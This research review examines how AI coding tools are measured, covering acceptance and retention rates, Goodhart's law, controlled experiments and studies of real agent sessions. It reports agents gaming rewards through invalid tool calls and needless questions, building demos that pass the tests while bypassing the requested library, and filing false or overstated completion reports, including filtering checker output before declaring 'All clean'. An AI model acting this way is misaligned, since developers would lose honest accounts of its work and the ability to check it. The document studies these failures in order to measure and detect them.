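Another Cursor test provides better evidence that retention can follow quality. Cursor gave some users' agents a tool for searching code by meaning, and both groups used the same model. Retention was 2.6% higher with the tool in repositories of at least 1,000 files, and dissatisfied requests were 2.2% higher without it (AI Engineer, 2026). Cursor also found 12.5% higher accuracy with the tool in a separate test, which AI Engineer describes as one of questions about codebases. Retention and a measure of correctness both improved with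 the tool, though nobody was training the model to raise retention.

### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Composer acts by making tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor originally threw away any training example that contained an invalid call, presumably because it looked like useless data. A failed task normally earned a negative reward, but a failed task with an invalid call earned no reward, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

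The other exploit was harder to recognize because it consisted of asking clarifying questions, which is the right response to an ambiguous request. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so Composer couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, and it began asking questions to avoid risky edits. The reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. Cursor saw in its monitoring that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward to stabilize it.

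This is nearly the same incentive as in Tab. Doing nothing earns 0, which is better than an attempt that will probably earn a negative reward. Making no suggestion is reasonable for a completion tool, since the developer just continues typing, but a user who has asked an agent to do a job still needs it done.

An agent could raise its retention rate by attempting fewer hard requests. Suppose it makes one edit per request, and users keep 95% of its edits on 60 easy requests and 60% on 40 hard ones. Retention is then 81%. If the agent starts asking questions instead of attempting the hard requests, retention rises to 95%, but the number of kept edits falls from 81 to 57.

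Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating a greater risk but also harder to get away with. In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score and nobody complains. Real users want their work done, so each exploit effectively becomes a bug report that exposes a flaw in the reward. But this argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, and that users can tell when they haven't got it.

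Developers can catch some of a model's workarounds in simulated training without waiting for users to complain. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one of them, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor found such workarounds by using AI agents as monitoring tools.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it to control something, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came from Keith Hoskin and was popularized by Marilyn Strathern, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025).

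*Embedded Agency* lists four ways in which this can happen, and the coding tools provide a plausible example of each:

- Regressional: the measure matches the goal only imperfectly, so whatever scores highest is partly lucky. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month, and the lead of one that does well in an A/B test may include some luck.
- Extremal: strong pressure leads to unusual cases where the old relationship fails. A one-token suggestion is very acceptable and almost useless.
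- Causal: the measure and the goal usually rise together, but a change affects only the measure. Hiding suggestions raises the acceptance rate without changing how the model writes code.
- Adversarial: the system itself manipulates the measure. Composer's broken tool calls fit this description.

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left the adversarial kind out of its experiments because its models weren't powerful enough for it. But Composer's behavior doesn't require a plan. If some broken calls happen by chance and avoid a penalty, training will make them more common.

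How much harm this pressure does depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the model M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the gap between them. When the gap follows a normal distribution, the effect of Goodhart's law is very weak, and choosing a higher M still tends to give a higher G. When very large gaps are common enough compared with very large values of G, the highest values of M come mostly from error, and among them a higher M goes with a lower G.

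The popular version of Goodhart's law is too strong for these products. GitHub's April release raised both the acceptance rate and the number of accepted suggestions, and nothing suggests that Composer's users ended up worse off. But the acceptance rate did fail as a measure of code quality, since the companies could raise it by showing fewer suggestions. A direct test would be to repeat GitHub's 2022 survey with the tuned models and see whether the 0.24 correlation between acceptance and perceived productivity still holds.

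### Would a false report leave a trace?

Both of Composer's exploits left visible traces, because broken tool calls produce errors and needless questions reduce the number of edits. A convincing false claim that a task is complete might do neither. This is an inference from the incentives, not a finding about any product, and neither Cursor nor GitHub reports a model learning to make such claims in the work described here.

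Suppose an agent changes a payment function but can't get the tests to run. If it admits this, some users will send an irritated reply or undo the change. If it claims that all the tests passed, most users will probably keep the code. When the reward depends only on these reactions, the false report scores better on average if users are less likely to catch it before the reward is calculated than they are to react badly to the honest report. For example, training would favor the false report if the chance of a bad reaction to the honest one were 30% and the chance of catching the false one in time were 10%.

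The time limit matters because Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while a fault in a payment function may take weeks to appear. Until then, the agent would appear on a dashboard to have improved, because its tool calls are valid, it makes as many edits as before, more of those edits persist and fewer users complain.

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. That should help when users try the finished software, but it could make things worse when they rely on the agent's report because there is too much code to read.

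Other parts of the training have the opposite effect. Simulated tasks reward code that works, which reduces the number of failures an agent could cover up. Cursor also penalizes Composer for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. But user feedback influences these rewards too, because it helps determine which behaviors the company tests and rewards, as Cursor's Lee Robinson explains in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026). And a test that only runs the code gives the same score whether or not the agent's report is honest.

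Comparing the agent's report with its command log would still expose the simplest lies, such as a claim about tests that never ran. A monitoring program could do this without waiting for a user to notice, and researchers can do it with session records to estimate how often reports are false. It is much harder to catch an agent that writes a test too weak to fail, runs it, and truthfully reports that it passed.

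## Controlled experiments that compare acceptance with correct work

Vendors can see which code users keep, but they usually have no right answer to compare it with. In an experiment, researchers choose the task, so they can test the finished code, ask experts to inspect it or time the work, and then check whether the people or agents who were satisfied with it were right. The earliest experiments studied completion and chat tools that are several generations old. The failure rates they found are out of date, but people probably still misjudge code in similar ways.

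### Acceptance and time spent on tasks

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. A control group had no AI help. Everyone else used one of seven models, through either completions or a chat window. A task counted as complete only if the code passed private tests.

The table shows the three models that provided completions, including two sizes of CodeLlama. Programmers without AI averaged 400 seconds per task.

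| Model | Suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating out of 10 | Time per task compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 4.2 | 10 seconds more |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 3.3 | 64 seconds less |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 5.1 | 78 seconds less |

The models rank in the same order by acceptance rate as by helpfulness rating, but not by time. A company choosing between the two CodeLlama models by acceptance rate would have picked the one that saved no time. GPT-3.5, however, came first on every measure.

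This evidence is only suggestive. Only GPT-3.5's time saving was statistically significant, and the gap between 9% and 5% could be due to chance. The times also include both people who used completions and people who used chat, while the acceptance rates cover only completions. None of the models significantly increased the number of tasks people completed.

Participants' comments help explain why they disliked CodeLlama-34b. More than half of those who used its completions complained that it lacked context, for example because it suggested code in the wrong programming language. People can reasonably reject many bad suggestions and still save time with the few good ones.

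Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, so retention matched task completion times better than acceptance did. But with only three models, CodeLlama-7b had a one-in-three chance of coming last on retention by luck. GitHub's 2022 survey had found almost no relationship between retention over a few minutes and how productive people felt. That is compatible with the result from Mozannar and colleagues, who compared retention with measured speed rather than opinions.

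### Insecure code and confident authors

Private tests can show that code works, but they rarely show that it is secure. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues asked 47 people, two-thirds of them undergraduates, to write short programs in which security mattered. An assistant was available to 33 of them, and all 47 could search the web. The assistant was built on Codex, an early OpenAI model that shares its name with the company's current coding agent. Two researchers graded each answer by hand.

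| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

A fifth task, formatting numbers in the language C, showed no large difference.

Some mistakes were clearly more common with the assistant. In the database task, 36% of the assistant's users left their code open to SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input, compared with 7% of the control group. When the researchers combined all the tasks and adjusted for experience and security training, the overall difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The control group had only 14 people, so the percentages in the table are rough estimates.

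The participants' confidence was misleading. On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. In the folder task, assistant users who wrote insecure answers rated their trust in the AI at 4.0 on average, while those who wrote secure answers rated it at 1.5. One participant in the signing task wrote tests and submitted the assistant's code after it passed them. The code was correct but insecure, and the tests checked only for correctness.

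Perry and colleagues treated copying the assistant's output as a form of acceptance. In the database task, people without security experience copied 25% of its outputs, more than in any other task, while people with it copied 7%. The researchers also compared each final answer with the closest AI output and found that 87% of the secure answers had needed significant edits. Those edits would have lowered measured retention, although they were part of how people arrived at secure code.

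Other research found less harm. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people writing C with an assistant introduced only 10% more security bugs than people without one. The C task was also the exception in Perry's study, so the effect may depend on the language and the kind of mistake that is easy to make in the task.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

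Students solving small exercises may be worse at judging code than professionals who know a project well. In early 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested 16 such professionals for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). They had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

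The developers took 19% longer to finish the jobs when they were allowed to use AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The changes went through each project's usual review, and their quality looked similar with and without AI, so better code doesn't seem to explain the extra time.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's generations. Becker and colleagues interpret this as a sign of unreliable tools, because developers often spent time reading, testing and repairing code before rejecting it. Accepted code could take more work too. Every developer reported having to modify AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. On a dashboard, the acceptance rate might still look healthy beside Copilot's 27% in 2022, although Copilot's figure counts completions and Cursor's counts agent or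 chat output.

Counting lines of code would have been even more misleading. Developers wrote 47% more lines for jobs of the same expected length when they could use AI. A company that measured output in lines would have reported a large gain, even though the tools were slowing its developers down. Some of the extra lines may have been useful.

These results are now out of date. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a larger trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase). For new recruits, the estimate was a 4% reduction (confidence interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

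METR thinks these estimates probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Measuring the time spent on a task had also become harder, because a developer might work on something else while an agent was running. The first trial is still good evidence that skilled people can misjudge how much a tool helps them, but its 19% slowdown doesn't fairly describe the effect of coding agents in late 2026.

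Researchers who can't run such a trial may have to infer productivity from the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) starts from this figure and concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with. The estimate assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and the extra lines in the 2025 trial are a reason to check that assumption.

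### Would maintainers merge code that passes the tests?

A test suite is often the first check on an agent's work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, and an agent's patch, or proposed code change, counts as a solution if it passes the project's tests. METR (2026) investigated whether the projects' maintainers would merge patches that pass. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches.

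In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. That figure allows for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, which METR estimated by including human-written patches. LeadDev gives a range from half to two-thirds, depending on the model. The reasons for rejection included poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failures in core functionality, according to a summary on daily.dev.

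A rejected patch may give the right result but ignore the project's conventions, which matter to a maintainer but much less to someone writing a program they will use once. The agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, also didn't get the chance a human contributor would normally have to respond to comments. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do.

Tests can also fail correct work. OpenAI points out that tests taken from a pull request were written to check one particular change, so they may be too strict and fail a different but equally good solution. A test score is therefore better evidence than acceptance about the behavior that the tests cover, but it can be wrong in either direction.

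### A perfect score without the requested library

An agent that can run the tests while it works may start building whatever the tests measure. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) examined this in *Building to the Test*, using GitHub Copilot's command-line agent with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. They gave the agent a working data table from Microsoft's Fluent UI, written in the web framework React, and asked for an equivalent in Angular, another web framework. The new version had to be a library of parts that other programs could reuse.

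The researchers judged the result with 222 tests of its behavior in a browser, such as whether clicking a column header sorts the rows. A library does nothing visible on its own, so the tests had to run on a small demo program that was supposed to use it. The agent worked under three conditions:

- It had no access to the tests.
- It could run the tests and see which ones failed, but not read them. Its instructions described them as an aid, "not as the goal".
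- It had the same access, without that warning and with less guidance on how to work.

Each model made three attempts under each condition, for 18 runs. Ma and colleagues then read the code to see whether the demo used the library for four functions: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around with the keyboard.

| Model | Score without the tests | Score with the tests available | Runs with tests available in which the demo bypassed the library for at least one function |
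|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 165–189 | 222 in all six runs | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 148–173 | 221–222 in five runs, 161 in one | 5 of 6 |

The run that scored 161 never used the tests. It produced a genuine but incomplete library, as did the runs without access.

In the seven runs that bypassed the library, the agent put working functions directly into the demo. The library either had its own versions, which the demo never called, or had none. The demo could pass the tests, but another program using the library would not get the tested functions.

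To confirm this, the researchers ran an ablation, in which they replaced a library function with one that did nothing and reran the tests. In one of the GPT-5.5 runs, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's column resizing disabled. In a Claude run whose demo did use the library, the same change left only 17 of the 29 passing. In all 12 cases where reading the code had shown that a library function was unused, disabling it had no effect.

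The agents' work reports mixed true and false statements. One GPT-5.5 run's report listed 222 passes and described a finished table with "standalone table primitives", meaning reusable parts. The pass count was nearly right (the researchers' own scoring found 221), but the agent had delivered only a single file of 1,758 lines, with no library. Another run's report listed new services for selection, sorting and sizing. Ma and colleagues also count this report as misleading, but it seems less serious because the services existed, although the demo didn't use them.

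A user who checked only the test result would probably accept this work. Retention could then be especially high, because nobody has a reason to edit library code that no program runs. The fault would appear when someone tried to reuse the library, perhaps months later.

The tests did help with the part of the task they measured. Without them, the agent missed 33 to 74 of the 222 behaviors, so a user who only wanted a working table would have been better off with the test-driven version. The experiment shows that an agent can get a perfect score and still omit a deliverable, even when the tests are fair. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that, with one task and two models, it can't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

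### Checking final messages against what agents did

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents the harder job of building, extending or improving other AI agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. For the building and extending jobs, each coding agent saw two example cases, and the researchers later tested the finished agent on six hidden cases.

In 11 of the 50 building runs, the product scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible examples by the end of development. Those products averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One was a script that had its two examples written into the code and failed on every new request.

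An AI model graded each product's source code without running it, but the grades didn't help much in finding the failures. Excluding the weakest builder's products, the average grade was 44.2 for products that scored zero on the hidden cases and 45.8 for the others. A human reviewer might do better, but this result is a warning against accepting an agent's work because the code looks complete.

For the building and improving jobs, the researchers also compared the final reports with the agents' own records. The records contradicted 9 of the 61 reports, or 15%. All nine were among the 40 reports in which agents claimed the work was complete, so 22.5% of those were false in some respect. In the other 21, agents admitted partial completion or failure.

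In most of the false reports from the building jobs, the agent claimed that its code worked or that it had checked the code, but it had never run the final version. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its bug-repair program produced the required output for both examples, but it had changed the file since its last test. This could be an honest mistake about which version it had tested, but it is still a false completion claim because the user would wrongly believe that the delivered code had been checked.

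Wang and colleagues counted a report as accurate if the agent truthfully said that its product passed both examples, even if the product then failed every hidden case. The 15% therefore understates how often a user would be disappointed after reading a positive report. AI tools proposed the labels, and the researchers reviewed them.

False reports were much rarer in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026), which tested 14 combinations of a model and the software that operates it. Each combination went through six small coding scenarios three times. Each scenario gave the agent a small code repository and a one-line request. The repository offered both a proper solution and a shortcut that looked finished, and a hidden check recorded which one the agent chose.

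Most combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut in the 12 runs that tested for this. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each did so twice. This is encouraging, but 12 runs are too few to rule out a fairly high rate. An agent that did this 22% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of not doing it in any of the 12 runs, assuming the runs were independent.

In a separate comparison, Parikh checked each final message against the agent's command log, looking for claims that tests had passed when the agent had run none, destructive commands that the agent never mentioned, and edits followed by almost no explanation. Gemini CLI had one of these problems in 5 of 18 runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in 2, while most combinations had none. Some of these problems are omissions, so the 5 and the 2 are not counts of false completion claims.

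The agents differed most when a user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. Claude Code and three other combinations always pointed out the contradiction, while Codex never did in six replies. The wrong behavior could easily get a higher acceptance rate here, because a user who gets the requested change without objection has little reason to reject it.

A report can mislead the user by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose an agent can't find last year's sales file, builds a chart from this year's figures alone, and accurately describes the chart. A search for contradicted claims wouldn't catch the omission, and the user wouldn't learn the most important fact, which is that last year's data is missing.

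### Why the rates differ so much

Part of the difference comes from how often agents fail. An agent can make a false completion claim about a whole task only if it hasn't completed it, so

- false completion claims per task = share of tasks left incomplete × share of those that the agent reports as complete

Suppose an agent reports half of its incomplete tasks as complete. If it leaves 4% of easy tasks incomplete, 2% of its reports on them will be false. If it leaves 60% of hard tasks incomplete, 30% will be false, though the agent is equally honest in both cases. Neither AgentSWE nor Parikh used a mix of tasks that resembles a normal working week. AgentSWE's jobs were so hard that the average score for building was 11.2 out of 100 on the hidden cases. Parikh's scenarios were small but deliberately offered a tempting shortcut.

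The studies also count different things, so it would make no sense to put their figures in one ranking of agents. The 15% in AgentSWE is a share of final reports, while the 7 of 12 runs in *Building to the Test* concern the structure of the delivered code, regardless of what the agent said about it. The half reported by METR is a share of patches that had already passed their tests, and it reflects maintainers' standards as well as errors.

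In Parikh's scenarios, Gemini 3.5 Flash's behavior also varied with the tool it ran in. It silently went along with the user's false claim in three of six replies in Gemini CLI and in all six in OpenCode. A rate measured in one tool may therefore not apply to the same model in another.

In ordinary use, a developer can question a report, try the program or ask for another attempt. These checks should catch some failures before the code is merged, and most of the agent experiments allowed none of them. But few users have 222 hidden tests, or the time to compare a final message with a long command log. Measuring how often false reports reach users, and how many of them users catch, would require records of real sessions.

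## Session records: which agent code is kept and whether agents' reports are true

Three linked studies from 2026 used records of real sessions. *SWE-chat* traced how much of the code that agents wrote was committed by developers. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined the first release of SWE-chat with another set of logs and searched both for developers' objections to an agent's work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) began with some of those objections, then compared each work report in a separate random sample from SWE-chat with what the agent had done.

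### How SWE-chat traces each line

The sessions come from public GitHub repositories whose developers chose to install Entire, a logging tool that saves the transcript of each session and links it to the resulting commit. By September 2026, the dataset had almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, and about 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

To find out who wrote a line, the researchers take the files as they stood before the commit and replay the agent's edits in order. After each edit, a program compares the new version of the file with the previous one and labels the new lines as the agent's. It then checks which of those lines are in the version the developer committed. This gives two rates:

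- coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit ÷ all lines the agent wrote, including those it later replaced
- code survival rate = agent lines in the commit ÷ agent lines still there when the agent finished

Suppose an agent writes 100 lines during a session, replaces 10 of them itself and leaves the other 90. If the developer commits 60 of those, coding efficiency is 60% and the code survival rate is 67%.

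In the September data, coding efficiency was 59.4% and the code survival rate was 65.4%. The abstract of *SWE-chat* uses the efficiency figure when it reports that 59% of agent-produced code "survives into user commits". An agent that improves its own first draft lowers its efficiency, so the survival rate is a better guide to what developers thought of the code. Developers deleted or did not commit 29.8% of everything the agents wrote, which was most of the loss. They rewrote only about 3% by hand.

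Despite its name, the code survival rate is closer to an acceptance rate by line than to a retention rate, because it counts only what developers included in the commit. Entire's records are not designed to follow the lines after that. According to Entire, its commands for looking up a line's origin rely on Git, which may credit the line to a different commit after someone combines or rearranges commits.

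The rates could be too high, because a developer who abandons an agent's work entirely may never commit the session log. They could also be too low, because developers sometimes delete an agent's code and put a version of it elsewhere. That seems to be rare, since the researchers checked 100 deletions by hand and found nothing like the deleted code in the commit for 92. A bigger limitation is that they could match lines to sessions unambiguously for only 47.7% of sessions.

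The first release, from April 2026, had 6,000 sessions and a coding efficiency of 44.3%. Better agents may explain some of the rise to 59.4%, but the number of repositories also grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The new 65% figure is not comparable with the old 44% because it is a different measure.

### Frequent pushback and high success ratings

In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back afterwards in another 45.7%. An AI model labeled a message as pushback if the user corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. On 100 test messages, its yes-or-no answers agreed with human labels 79% of the time, so the 45.7% is a rough figure. It also includes turns where users changed their minds, which isn't the agent's fault.

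A Stanford database uses *SWE-chat* to score agents. It treats an answer as "accepted" if the user does not push back in the next message. A user who believes a false report has no reason to object, so it counts as a success.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each session and rated its success from 0 to 100. *SWE-chat* reports that 87.5% of sessions scored 50 or more and concludes that agents generally fulfill users' requests. But 50 is a low threshold, because the model was instructed to give scores of 50 to 69 to sessions in which a significant part of the work is incomplete or has a known defect. The average score was 73.2, which is in the range for sessions that meet the main goal but leave minor issues.

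Missing sessions could change the average considerably. If developers had abandoned another 20% of sessions without a log, and each scored zero, the average would be 58.6.

The ratings also depend partly on the user's reaction. The instructions tell the model to consider thanks, commits and a natural end to the conversation, as well as test results and the code itself. If an agent falsely reports that a feature works, and the user thanks it and commits the code, the session may well get a high score.

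Users can push back frequently and still give high ratings, because they often correct an agent several times before they are satisfied. The pushback shows that many developers are checking something, but we can't tell from it whether they are reading the code or just trying out the program.

### Why users keep more when the agent writes nearly everything

SWE-chat calls a session "vibe coding" if the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, and "collaborative" if the agent wrote some of it but less than 99%. Vibe coding sessions made up 41% of sessions overall, and their share rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in the most recent months.

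| Type of session | Coding efficiency | Code survival rate | Security warnings introduced per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.12 |
| Collaborative | 55.9% | 62.6% | 0.15 |
| Vibe coding | 65.0% | 69.9% | 0.47 |

Developers kept more of the agent's code when vibe coding. The researchers suggest that the agent's output may have suited those tasks better, or that users may have looked at it less carefully.

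The definition of vibe coding explains a little of the gap. A session counts as collaborative if the user rewrites more than 1% of the committed lines by hand, which removes some of the more heavily edited work from the vibe-coding group. But hand rewriting accounts for only about 1 of the 9 percentage points between the two efficiency figures. About 5 come from users deleting less code and 3 from agents replacing less of their own.

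The security results fit better with the explanation of less scrutiny. Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns linked to security weaknesses, scanned the files before and after each commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 3.8 times as many warnings per added line as human-only commits. Collaborative commits also contained agent-written code, but their rate was only slightly above the human-only rate, which suggests that a developer's involvement lowers the rate.

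However, the developers in this comparison chose how they worked, and they may have chosen vibe coding for new projects or for prototypes where security matters less. Also, a third of the warnings came from a single rule about how automated workflows on GitHub refer to other people's code, so projects that set up many such workflows would look worse.

Very large human commits could also be distorting the human rate. The overall rate was 0.13 warnings per 1,000 lines. If that figure pools all the added lines, vibe-coded commits supplied at most about 6% of them, despite coming from 41% of sessions, so human-only commits must have been far larger. Some may have included generated files or outside libraries, which would add many lines and perhaps few warnings.

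Users pushed back about equally often in all types of session, so vibe coders don't accept everything. They may be running the program and complaining about what they see, which would catch a broken button but not an insecure database query. Reviewers could check whether the kept code was better by grading random samples of kept lines from both groups without knowing which group each sample came from.

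### False reports among developers' complaints

Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from SWE-chat and the rest from SpecStory, a tool that exports the chat histories of coding assistants. They looked for "misalignment", defined as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back.

An AI model read each session and listed such episodes. In a second pass, it discarded nearly half of them because the quoted conversation didn't support the complaint, which left 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

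The agent misreported its own work in 22.58% of the episodes, typically by claiming success too early. In one session, a developer asked an agent to confirm that every part of a task was finished and working. The agent reported that all ten items were in place. When the developer then tried to add an IP address, it failed with an error because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

The 22.58% is a share of episodes and amounts to about 3,640 of them. These occurred in at most 18% of sessions, and in fewer if some sessions had more than one. The study didn't count how many reports were true, so neither percentage is the chance that a given report is false.

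Tang and colleagues found that the share of episodes with inaccurate self-reporting rose between February 2025 and April 2026, and Yang and colleagues cite this trend when they describe false reporting as a growing concern. But the number of episodes per user message fell over the same period, so the number of false reports per message may have fallen too. For example, if episodes fell from 100 to 60 per 1,000 messages while the share rose from 20% to 25%, the number involving a false report would fall from 20 to 15.

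The rise may also come from a change in which tools people used. Misreporting made up 26.66% of episodes in command-line tools, compared with 20.36% in code editors, and more of the later sessions used the command line. When Tang and colleagues analyzed the two kinds of tool separately, misreporting's share of episodes still rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

### The claims nobody challenged

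A false claim enters this count only if the user notices it and complains in the chat:

- false claims recorded = false claims made × share that users notice × share of those that users complain about

Suppose agents make 100 false claims, and users notice 40 and complain about 30. If users later check less and notice only 20, they might complain about 15. The number of recorded complaints would halve even though agents made just as many false claims. The fall in misalignment per message could therefore partly reflect less checking, although agents have also improved.

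Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses the many cases where developers reject code without comment or fix it themselves. It also misses every false claim that a developer believed, and those claims are the least likely to lower acceptance and retention rates.

The share of coding agents' failures that users don't mention is unknown, but Potts and Sudhof (2026) estimated it for chatbots in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*. They had an AI model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and it found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Monitoring based on complaints and corrections would have caught only 12% of the failed conversations, and the other 9% were mixed cases.

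The 79% probably overstates the problem for coding agents. Most of these conversations had only one user message, so the user had no later message in which to complain. Among conversations with more than one user message, 50% of failures were invisible. Developers can also run the program and see some failures. Even so, if 50% of coding agents' failures were invisible, counting complaints would miss half of them.

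### Yang's four kinds of false claim

Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 passages that Tang and colleagues had marked as inaccurate self-reporting in SWE-chat. They kept the cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. After checking the records, they sorted 339 claims into four categories.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
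|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reports that all changes to a web page are in place, but some of its input fields are unchanged |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reports 14 pending to-do items when there are 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presents a guess about why an app is silent as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent says a fix is already in a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

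(The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because a claim can belong to more than one category.)

Most claims in the largest category are false completion claims. In the staged tests by Wang and colleagues, too, the agent had claimed completion in every report that the records contradicted. Selection may have made this category larger in Yang's cases, because a user soon notices if a feature doesn't work but may never check a number or a technical explanation.

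These claims often accompanied real work. In one case, an agent filtered the output of a code checker so that it showed little more than the number of files checked, and then reported "All clean." The check had run, but the filtered output didn't show whether it had found errors. Later checks found a formatting error.

Dealing with a false claim took a median of three further user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. The times exclude the gap between the agent's reply and the user's next message, so they understate the delay. Acceptance, retention and churn don't reflect this extra work unless it also leads someone to change the code.

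### How many reports contain a false claim

To estimate how common the problem was without relying on complaints, Yang and colleagues randomly selected 500 SWE-chat sessions. They excluded sessions that had no usable work report, were out of scope or were unclear, which left 435 reports, one per session.

One researcher checked the claims in each report against the preceding conversation, commands and results, and another verified the labels. They labeled a claim unfaithful if the evidence contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond the evidence, but not just because there was no test.

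They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%). The margin of sampling error is about 4.5 percentage points either way.

The 37% figure includes reports with small errors, so it isn't the share of tasks that agents failed. One report, for example, described a list as having "infinite scroll" when the user had to click a "Load more" button, which the user might not mind and might even prefer. That counts the same as a report of a deployment that never happened. Yang and colleagues didn't grade severity in this sample or publish a breakdown of the false claims across the four categories, so the share of reports with a serious false completion claim is unknown.

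The 37% could also be lower than the true share of reports with at least one false claim. The researchers didn't count claims as false if they couldn't resolve them or hadn't extracted them from the report. They also took one report per session, so a report from a long session was less likely to be selected than one from a short session.

The accuracy figures that Yang and colleagues published for their detector imply that 484 of 2,356 claims, or about 21%, were unfaithful. The reports averaged nearly six claims each. If false claims were scattered at random, roughly 70% of reports would contain at least one. Only 37% did, which suggests that false claims cluster in some reports. A developer who finds one false claim in a report should probably check the others.

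In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the Docent team at Transluce, an AI research organization, used an AI judge to look for "overselling" in 4,788 SWE-chat sessions. An agent oversold its work if its messages would give a reasonable user too favorable a picture of it when an accurate account was easily available. The judge found overselling in 34.7% of the sessions, but severe overselling in only 1.8%. A claim counted as severe if it was flagrant, such as a made-up test result, or had serious consequences, as when an agent hid that untested code was live.

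The 34.7% and 37.24% rates are close, but they don't confirm each other. Transluce counted whole sessions, which can contain many reports, and ignored claims that wouldn't mislead a reasonable user. Yang and colleagues counted single reports and included smaller errors. The rate also varies greatly with the users and their work. The judge found overselling in only 5.7% of Transluce's own coding sessions.

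### What passive measures would record in three cases

Yang and colleagues describe three cases in which the agent did real work and then misreported the result.

In case r6748, a pull request had conflicts with the main project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests successfully, pushed the result and reported "Done." But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request used a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the pull request was unchanged. After the user pointed this out, the agent eventually pushed the same merge commit to the contributor's branch.

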